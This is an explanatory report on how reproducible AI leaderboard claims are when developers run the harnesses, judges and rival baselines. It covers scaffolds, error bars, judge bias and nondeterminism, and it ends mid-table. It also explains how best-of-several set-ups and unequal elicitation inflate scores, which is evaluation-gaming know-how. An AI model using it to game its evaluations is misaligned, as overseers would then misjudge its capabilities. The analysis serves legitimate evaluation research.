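# Reproducibility of AI leaderboard claims when the authors run the judges and the baselines

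## How a model comparison is produced and who runs each part

A leaderboard claim is a statement that one artificial intelligence (AI) model or method ranks above another on a named test. Such claims usually concern language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers often publish them in capability reports, which are launch posts, papers or "system cards" describing what their new models can do. The report typically centres on a table in which each row is a benchmark (a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) and each column is a model. The columns include the developer's own model and its baselines, the rival or earlier models it is compared with.

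The developer often runs parts of the comparison in addition to publishing the table. It may run the tests, write the software that delivers the questions, pick another AI model to mark the answers, and produce some of its rivals' scores as well as its own. A rival's score that the developer produced is a self-run baseline. None of this makes a score wrong, but anyone who wants to know whether another team would arrive at the same ranking has to know who made each choice behind it.

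### One row, from task to headline

Google DeepMind launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) includes results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 76.2%, two earlier Gemini models 70.3% and 58.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 66.1%. No score is listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

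A benchmark's creators write the tasks and decide what changes between versions. The model's developer decides whether to use the benchmark and sometimes how much of it to run. For instance, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble, according to a guide to benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark's organisers may also hold back some of the questions, as they do with the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles that also has a public part. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 by replacing a chart of public-set scores with semi-private scores that the organisers had reported. It also disclosed that it had trained the model on the public training and test questions, though not on the semi-private ones.

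The next part is the harness, the software that feeds questions to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Whoever runs the harness chooses the prompt (the wording around each question) and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Epoch AI found that four software libraries use four different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When it varied the prompt and temperature for one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

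The developer mostly controls which version of a model is tested. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, while an alias is a name that may point to a new version without notice. Google tested its model under the name "gemini-3.5-flash", which carries no date. It sent the tasks through its own API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model on a company's servers. When a developer lets anyone download a model, many companies may host it, and the host can also affect the result. Epoch AI sent identical questions to several hosts of the same open models and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short. In one case, the setting for how long a model should reason was not passed on properly, so all three effort levels performed the same.

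For a task like those in Terminal-Bench, the model also needs a scaffold, the part of the harness that lets it act as an agent: its tools, memory, instructions and step limits. Google DeepMind's method notes for the launch, *Model Evaluation* (2026), restrict the row to the benchmark's default scaffold, Terminus 2. This is defensible because it holds the software constant across the columns, but the choice of scaffold affects the scores. A table compiled by the trade publication R&D World (2026) from developers' own materials lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on the same benchmark when it works through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. That is 5.2 points above its score in Google's row, where it leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.0 points. R&D World also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic moved it from Terminus 2 to another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. A single row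 can hardly serve both of the purposes that Epoch AI sensibly distinguishes: comparing models, which suits a common scaffold, and testing what is possible at the frontier, which suits each developer's best product.

The next step is scoring. On Terminal-Bench, test scripts check whether the agent completed the task, so the benchmark's author has decided most of the scoring in advance. On a multiple-choice test, a program searches the model's reply for a letter, a step called answer extraction. The program can mark a right answer wrong if it doesn't recognise the format, and the person who writes the harness decides which formats it accepts. Free-form answers usually need a judge, which is a language model that marks them.

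Last, somebody has to turn many attempts into one number. According to its notes, Google normally reports "pass@1" for its own models, which is the share of tasks the model solves on a single attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, Google averaged five complete runs. A more generous rule is "pass@8", which credits a task if any of eight attempts succeeds. An outside evaluator faces these decisions too, and more if it publishes a composite. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method page of a benchmarking firm, describes an index that combines nine tests. The firm runs some of them once and others three or five times, and gives each a weight between 5% and 15%, so a model's rank on the index depends on those weights.

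### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

Evaluators use judges in two ways. In the first, single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and marks it, usually against a reference answer or a list of criteria. Suppose the question is which element has atomic number 26, the reference answer is "iron", and a model replies "That would be Fe." A judge should mark the reply right, though a program that looks for the word "iron" would mark it wrong. Artificial Analysis uses such a judge, which it calls an equality checker, to grade answers to a set of 1,000 expert questions. For a test on long PDF documents, it has a judge apply a rubric, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion.

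In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Two models might each draft a letter declining a job offer, and the judge might choose the second because it is warmer and half as long. The method needs no reference answer, which makes it attractive for writing, advice and office work. However, the verdict only ranks the two answers against each other, and it depends on the judge's taste.

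A common way to turn such verdicts into a score is to choose one fixed reference model and compare every other model with it. The win rate is then

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of comparisons.

If a model's answers beat the reference model's on 290 prompts out of 500, tie on 20 and lose on 190, its win rate is (290 + 10) ÷ 500, or 60%, with each tie counted as half a win. A second model with a 55% win rate against the same reference would rank lower, although no judge has compared the two models' answers with each other. The second model could still win that direct comparison, because the win rate counts how often a model's answers beat the reference, not by how much. Whoever picks the prompts, the judge and the reference model therefore has a good deal of influence over the ranking.

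The alternative is to compare many models with one another and fit ratings to the results, as chess federations do with the Elo system. On the conventional Elo scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 126 points ahead of the earlier Gemini 4 Argon on a pairwise test of office work. If the firm uses the conventional scale, Carbon should win about two out of three comparisons with Argon.

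### Three sources for a rival's score

Researchers comparing their model with a rival's can copy the rival's score from the rival's own report, run the rival's model themselves, or take the score from a third party.

Copying a rival's published score takes little work, and the rival had every reason to get the best out of its own model. But the score comes from a different set-up and perhaps a different version of the model. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 scores that OpenAI had published in March 2023. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan points out that OpenAI had since moved on to GPT-4 Turbo. He looked at a Microsoft team's results for the newer model and found it ahead of Claude on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. He did not think Anthropic's choice unreasonable (its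 report mentioned the higher Microsoft figures in a footnote), and from his own use he still thought Claude 3 Opus was slightly better.

When a claimant runs the rival's model, both models go through the same harness. The risk is then unequal elicitation, meaning unequal effort on the prompts, settings and tools that bring out a model's best performance. The interface alone can affect the score. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own API implementation and the generic one that many evaluators use. A claimant who used the generic one would have badly understated the model's performance while following common practice.

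Requests to a competitor's servers also fail. For the launch of Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, Google ran rival models on several science and programming contests because no published scores existed. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that Google left out Claude Opus 4.6 on the chemistry and mathematics olympiads after receiving empty responses, and GPT-5.2 on the programming contests after persistent timeouts. It left those cells blank, which was arguably more favorable to the rivals than entering zeros. Epoch AI, in its experiment on hosts, counted errors that survived three retries as wrong answers, so the same fault can produce a gap in one table and a low score in another. Google also used Gemini as the judge on the physics and chemistry olympiads, and independent experts confirmed that Google's own model had reached gold-medal level.

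A third party has less at stake in who wins and can treat all models alike, but its results still depend on what the developer serves. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes safety-flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It recorded such hand-overs in about 8% of tasks, so the score reflects both models. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The first set is closer to what a customer receives, while the second measures what Fable 5 will do alone with its safeguards on, rather than what it could do without them.

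Many tables combine figures from different sources. Google's notes for Gemini 3.5 Flash let readers trace two neighbouring rows in one such table. The news site Neowin (2026) printed a copy of the table that includes the rivals' figures for the second row.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Source of score | SWE-Bench Pro | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.2% | Google's run | 55.1% | Google's run |
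| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | Google's run | 49.6% | Google's run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | Public leaderboard | 54.2% | Google's run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | Public leaderboard | 64.3% | Anthropic's report |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | Public leaderboard | 58.6% | OpenAI's report |

The Terminal-Bench row combines two sources but uses one scaffold. In the SWE-Bench Pro row, Google ran its models in an internal version of its own Antigravity software, while the other two companies' figures come from whatever set-ups those companies used. Google's model trails in that row, so Google can't be accused of arranging the comparison to win. Readers still can't tell how much of the 3.5-point gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 comes from the models and how much from the software around them.

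Prompts can also differ between the models being compared. Chan found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, which the model achieved by reasoning step by step before answering. The post compared this with rival models' scores obtained without that technique. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed the technique in a caption but did not make clear there that the other models had not used it.

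Comparison tables can also have missing scores. The table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has no score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in 14 of its 20 benchmark rows. An empty cell may mean that the rival's developer never published a result, that a run failed, or that nobody ran the test. A reader who counts wins is therefore counting over a different set of tests for each rival.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

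Checking a score can mean repeating, reproducing or replicating it. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) builds on definitions of these terms from the Association for Computing Machinery. A result is repeatable if the original authors can obtain it again with their original code and data. It is reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the authors' code and data. It is replicable if a different team obtains the same result, or one that agrees with it, using different code, different data or both. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers and found that earlier literature had used the three terms interchangeably, so a paper that reports a "replication" may describe any of these checks.

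On Terminal-Bench, Google repeats its 76.2% if it runs the tasks again with Terminus 2 and gets about the same score. An outside team reproduces the score if it gets about the same result with the same tasks, scaffold, settings and model version. If the team writes a new scaffold and Gemini 3.5 Flash still scores just below GPT-5.5, the team has replicated the ranking, which is the stronger finding because the order no longer depends on one scaffold. Outsiders cannot reproduce the SWE-Bench Pro score without Google's internal version of Antigravity. They can only attempt a replication, and if their score is lower, they will not know whether the problem is in Google's figure or their own harness.

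### Why developers test their own models

One good reason developers test their own models is that outsiders may not have access to them. A developer needs scores while it is still building a model, before any outsider can run it, and some models never reach outsiders. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. When outside firms do test a model early, it is usually because the developer gave them access. Artificial Analysis, for example, published its scores for Gemini 4 Carbon while Google was still limiting the model to selected users. Still, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of confidential outside evaluations, it wrote that "we don't rely on internal testing alone".

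Money and labour also affect who runs an evaluation. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results, but Epoch AI did only four runs in its comparison of hosts because of the cost, and a company that resells access to models donated part of the computing credits. Tests in which an agent works through long tasks also need scaffolds and virtual machines that somebody has to build and maintain. Developers also know details about their own models that an outsider may learn only after publishing a score that is too low. For example, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the generic one.

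A developer gains customers, investment and prestige from a high rank, and it makes dozens of small decisions in producing the comparison, many of which have more than one reasonable answer. Those decisions can favor its own model even if no one cheats. Engineers will look for a bug when their own model scores poorly, but they have less reason to investigate when a rival does. A team that tries several prompts and keeps the best has tuned its model to the test, and it may not have done the same for the baselines. Chan argues that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, since model performance is hard to know, and that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct even where the headline misleads. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs, which is reassuring about their honesty. But GPQA-Diamond is fairly simple to run, and a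 developer has much more to decide when the test is a long task in a terminal.

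## The arithmetic of a gap between two scores

A test contains a limited number of questions, and a model would probably score a little higher or lower on another set of the same kind. Before asking who ran a comparison, a reader needs to know whether the lead is bigger than chance alone would produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual method. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score would typically move from one draw to the next. That typical movement is the standard error. When every answer is simply right or wrong,

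standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions.

Suppose a developer's model scores 72% on a 500-question test and a rival's model scores 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If a reader knows only the two totals, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 2-point gap, from −3.6 to +7.6 points, so the data are consistent with the rival's model being better.

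That calculation ignores something useful. Both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired analysis takes the difference between the models on each question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results,

standard error of the gap = √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2 × *r* × *SE*₁ × *SE*₂).

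With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points and the interval runs from −2.0 to +6.0, so the lead is still unresolved. The first model alone is right on about 57 questions and the rival alone on about 47, while both are right or both are wrong on the other 396. If the two models were equally accurate, the first would still win at least 57 of the 104 questions on which they differ about one time in five.

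A paired comparison requires both models' results on each question. A developer has these if it runs both models, but usually not if it copies a rival's total from a report. Running the baseline itself therefore lets a developer report the tighter error bars, but it also risks eliciting the two models' abilities unequally.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable default. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to that of one model's score, as it would be with a correlation of 0.5. But the correlation varies between pairs. In *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026), pairs of models that each scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of about 12,000 questions, gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. If exactly one model were right whenever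 the two differed, the correlation for a pair scoring 72% and 70% would be between about 0.1 and 0.6. The real correlations should be somewhat higher, because two models can give different answers and both be wrong.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *d* at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* ÷ *d*²

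questions, where *v* is the variance of the per-question difference between the models. In his example, which assumes no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The two models above have a *v* of about 0.21, so a 2-point gap would take about 4,000 questions, eight times as many as the test contains.

### Small tests and related questions

Many benchmarks have far fewer than 500 questions, and the usual interval is less reliable on them. It depends on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when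 a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For a model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model will always be right.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. On the 500-question test, it moves the ends of the 72% model's interval by less than 0.2 points, so the choice of method hardly matters. The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that one model is better. For scores of 72% and 70%, the higher-scoring model has about a 76% probability of being better if the two sets of results are treated as independent. "Probably better" is a fairer description of this result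 than "no difference", but a launch table that puts the higher score in bold doesn't give readers either description.

A test can also give less information per question when its questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems made from templates with changeable details. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates.

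The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical system, differences between projects account for only about 3% of the variation in results. Still, Qiu found that drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. A developer that reports results on a subset of a benchmark should therefore say which tasks it dropped as well as how many.

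### Which errors shrink

Question sampling is only one source of error. A model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, a judge may mark the same answer differently, and the set-up (the prompt, scaffold, settings and choice of judge) may suit one model better than the other. In simplified form,

variance of the gap = *Q* ÷ *n* + *G* ÷ (*n* × *k*) + *J* ÷ (*n* × *k* × *m*) + *S*,

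where each model answers each of *n* questions *k* times and the judge marks each answer *m* times. *Q* measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, *G* the randomness in their answers, *J* the randomness in the judge's verdicts, and *S* the uneven effect of the set-up. Only *S* has nothing beneath it.

| Source of error | More questions | More answers per question | More verdicts per answer | More judges or set-ups |
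|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Shrinks | No change | No change | No change |
| Random variation in answers | Shrinks | Shrinks | No change | No change if the answers are reused |
| Random variation in verdicts | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Set-up or judge that suits one model | No change | No change | No change | Shrinks if the leanings differ |

Having models answer each question more than once can make much smaller gaps detectable. Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Under his assumptions, having each model answer every question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would add little, because the choice of questions alone keeps that gap above 6.6 points.

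On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that a gap between two typical models must reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired analysis of single attempts. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. He finds that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to the error in a paired gap than the choice of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that differences between questions account for most of the error on MMLU, but this is the error in an average score, where variation in difficulty counts in full. Much of that variation cancels in the gap Wang measures.

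Some published error bars cover only the randomness between runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, reports how much results vary when a model repeats the same 89 tasks. Wang calls this incorrect because it leaves out the choice of tasks. This omission doesn't matter to an outside team reproducing a score, since the team uses the same tasks and should expect variation between runs. But a claim that one model is better at terminal work in general has to allow for other tasks too.

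The judge's random variation is often a minor source of error in a total score. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that it largely averages out for a leaderboard's main judge, and that the limited sample of prompts adds more uncertainty to the order of neighbouring models. Repeating a run does not average out a judge's consistent biases. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, points out that the effects of a given prompt and judge stay the same from run to run.

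More data can make a confidence interval less reliable by narrowing it around the wrong number. Messing simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. He had three judges score the matches under five prompts each and took the average of all fifteen combinations as the true value. Intervals from a single judge and prompt were reasonable at 100 matches, but at 2,000 the nominal 95% interval contained that average only 78% of the time.

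A judge's bias matters to a leaderboard claim only if it affects the two models differently. A harsh judge that takes five points off every model's score does not change the gap between them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the error in scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks, to differences in how judges mark. Some of that error may affect all the models equally, and that part would not change their ranking.

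Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, isolates the part of a judge's error that does not cancel when one score is subtracted from another. He had nine judges score 42 combinations of model and prompt on a scale from 0 to 5, and estimated how much each judge favoured particular combinations beyond what the other judges would support. In his equations, this term is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of questions. It sets a noise floor, the gap below which the test cannot show which model is better. With one judge, the floor on MT-Bench was 0.63 points at 30 questions and 0.54 at 80. Anand also collected 17 improvements that other papers had reported on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points on the same scale, and all 17 were below the floor.

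Those 17 improvements may still be real. The floor applies to claims meant to hold under another judge, and Anand's panel included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one. MT-Bench's own instructions to the judges also separated models better than his general ones, and using them lowered the 30-question floor to 0.56. Neither point does much to support a typical improvement of 0.17, which is well below even that lower floor.

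In a smaller experiment with four judges, asking them to choose between two answers removed most of this judge-specific error. But it also introduced an order bias. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. An evaluator can cancel the average effect of order by judging each pair in both orders. Using more prompts in a fixed order would not cancel it.

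The choice of scaffold can produce the same kind of error. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. After he allowed for overall differences between models and between scaffolds, the fit between a particular model and scaffold still moved scores by a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, the standard deviation for a gap between two models is about 4.9 points. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard, and his wider intervals separated none. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's table, which uses a later version of the benchmark, is well within that range.

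### What an imperfect judge does to a gap

A judge makes two kinds of mistake when it marks answers right or wrong. It rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones. If *p* is the model's true share of right answers, then

observed score = *p* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong answers accepted).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that a raw judged score is generally a biased estimate of accuracy. How this bias affects the gap between two models' scores depends on whether the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both.

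If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, a model with a true score of 72% gets 0.72 × 95 + 0.28 × 10 = 71.2%, and a model with a true score of 70% gets 69.5%. The true gap of 2.0 points shrinks to 1.7. In general, when the error rates are the same for both models, the judge multiplies the gap by the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, here 0.85. Statisticians call this factor Youden's *J*. As long as it is positive, equal error rates cannot reverse a ranking, but they make a real lead harder to detect.

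Now suppose both models truly score 70% and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from each. It accepts 15% of the first model's wrong answers, perhaps because they are more fluent, and 10% of the second's. The observed scores are

- first model: 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 15 = 71.0%
- second model: 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 10 = 69.5%

The judge has created a lead of 1.5 points between equal models. This is smaller than the standard error on 500 questions, which is about 2 points, but on 10,000 questions the standard error would be below half a point and the false lead would look decisive. The false lead also grows with the difficulty of the test, because there are more wrong answers for the judge to accept. If both models truly scored 30%, the same judge would produce a false lead of 3.5 points.

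Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger errors in practice. Judges marked MMLU-Pro answers from two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the answer key gave the true scores. In mathematics Gemma led by 0.3 points, but the judge Mistral Large put it 4.6 points behind. In biology Gemma led by 4.8 points, and the same judge put it 12.7 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones, with a Youden's *J* of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3 relative to Qwen in both subjects, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3.

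People can correct for a judge's mistakes by marking a sample of answers to estimate the judge's error rates. The simplest correction subtracts the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from the observed score, then divides by Youden's *J*. With the right rates for each model, it turns both 71.0% and 69.5% back into 70%. But human marking is expensive, so an evaluator may be tempted to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. If the evaluator uses the second model's rates for both, the first model's corrected score is (71.0 − 10) ÷ 0.85, or 71.8%, and its false lead grows to 1.8 points. Fiedler found the same problem in biology, where the shared correction increased Mistral Large's false lead over Gemma from 12.7 points to 33.0. A different method that used human marks for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

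A judge's overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether it will rank two models correctly. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated drug trial in which software labels patients' records. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on their scale. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94% accurate, but with errors mostly in one group of patients, gave 0.37 and 1.43. Random errors moved the estimate towards zero, but errors concentrated in one group could move it in either direction. The judge's error rates on each model's answers would therefore be more useful evidence for a leaderboard claim.

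### Choosing the best of several set-ups

A simple formula estimates how much a developer gains by reporting its own model's best result and running the baseline once. Suppose the results of *k* set-ups are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*. Then

average gain = *c* × *s*,

where *c* is the average value of the largest of *k* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Messing uses the same formula to estimate how much developers can gain by picking their best result.

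For ten set-ups, *c* is about 1.54. If the results vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten adds about 2.3 points on average. A baseline run once gains nothing on average, so two equally good models end up about 2.3 points apart, which is more than the lead in the 72% against 70% example. Most of the gain comes from the first few set-ups. The best of two adds 0.8 points, the best of five 1.7, and the best of twenty 2.8.

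The 2.3-point gain depends on the results being independent and following a bell curve. Ten variants of one prompt will probably give related results, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the gain to about 1.6 points. A few unusually good or bad set-ups would make the bell curve a poor fit. If the baseline also gets ten attempts with the same spread of results, the average advantage disappears, although chance can still favour either side.

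The reason the results differ also matters. If one prompt suits the model, its advantage will return when another team uses that prompt, and the objection is that the rival didn't have the same chance. If the differences are random, the gain will tend to vanish on a second run. Randomness alone could produce enough variation. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model, repeated runs of a 500-question test with the same set-up would vary by about 1.8 points. A developer could guard against reporting a random gain by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

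Averaging over judges and prompts reduces the gain from submitting many variants of a model and keeping the best. Messing estimated this gain for 27 equally good variants submitted to Chatbot Arena, using a median of 163 matches per model. With one judge and one prompt in place of human voters, the gain was 56 Elo points. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced it to 32. At 3,464 votes per model, he projected a gain of 41 points with the single judge and prompt, but only 7 with averaging.

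Developers can also publish every result they obtain. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared their system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler one. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system led on correctness by 0.060 when the judge could see a record of how it had worked. It trailed by 0.010 when the judge saw only the answers, and by 0.118 when a different language model wrote the answers. The interval around the 0.060 lead ran from −0.080 to +0.200. They concluded that their system was not reliably more correct, but claimed an advantage in completeness. It led on completeness by 0.226 when the judge saw only the answers, with an interval entirely above zero. Human raters who did not know which system had written each answer also found it more complete.

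## Experiments that re-run or replace the judge while the answers stay fixed

Evaluation software typically asks a judge for one verdict per comparison. Researchers can test how much a result depends on that verdict by saving the models' answers and having a judge mark them again. If the same judge marks them under the same instructions, any change comes from the judge or the computers it runs on. Using a different judge also introduces differences between the two judges' standards. A full re-run of a benchmark would usually vary more, because the models would write new answers too.

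### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

To make verdicts repeatable, evaluators often set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable token (a word or part of a word). They also pin the judge to one snapshot, so that its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. Even with both precautions, a model that a company hosts for many customers sometimes gives different verdicts on the same answers.

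A computer stores numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that hosts process several requests together in a batch, and that the software doing the arithmetic chooses an order of addition to suit the batch's size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

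These differences rarely matter when one token is much more probable than the others. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can decide which one the model picks. All later text depends on that choice, so a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict has many chances to reach a different one.

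Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this cause directly in September 2025. In a post that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, the company's researchers argued that the main cause is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. A common explanation had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The researchers then wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, the small open model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The fix reduced throughput by about 61.5%, though another team later cut the loss to about 34%.

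That experiment establishes the cause for a model the researchers could run themselves. Outsiders can't inspect the servers behind a commercial judge, so other causes remain suppositions there. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites tests in which the number and type of processors, and the precision of the arithmetic, changed models' answers at temperature zero. If a host spreads requests over different machines, it could therefore return different verdicts. Another possible cause is routing in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that server load and tiny numerical differences can affect which ones. The same paper describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds, in which the outputs diverged at only a small number of positions. This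 confirms that outputs can vary on a commercial service but doesn't identify the cause.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero still makes its verdicts considerably more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a test on 29 questions, lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at one.

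### Ten runs of four judges

Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, measured how the remaining differences affect a leaderboard. Ten models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered each prompt in three benchmarks once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 then each judged the saved answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

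All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform. Ayyagari called them by alias, but the platform reported the same version of each judge throughout. The judges had to return their verdicts in a fixed format because, in a pilot that allowed free text, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict.

The flip rate is the chance that two identical runs give different verdicts on the same item. Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs. If a judge prefers a model's answer in seven runs and the reference answer in three, 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, and the flip rate for that item is 47%. The judge's overall flip rate is the average across all items. It can be split into two parts:

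flip rate = waver fraction × average flip rate on the items that waver.

The waver fraction is the share of items on which the verdict changes at least once in the ten runs. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, the waver fraction was 12.5% and the flip rate on those items was 39.6%, which gives an overall flip rate of 4.9%. A single re-run would change about one verdict in 20, although at least one in eight can change. More runs could raise the waver fraction but not lower it, so waver fractions for different judges are comparable only if the number of runs is the same.

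| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs of runs with a different top three, Arena-Hard | Pairs of runs with a different top five, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
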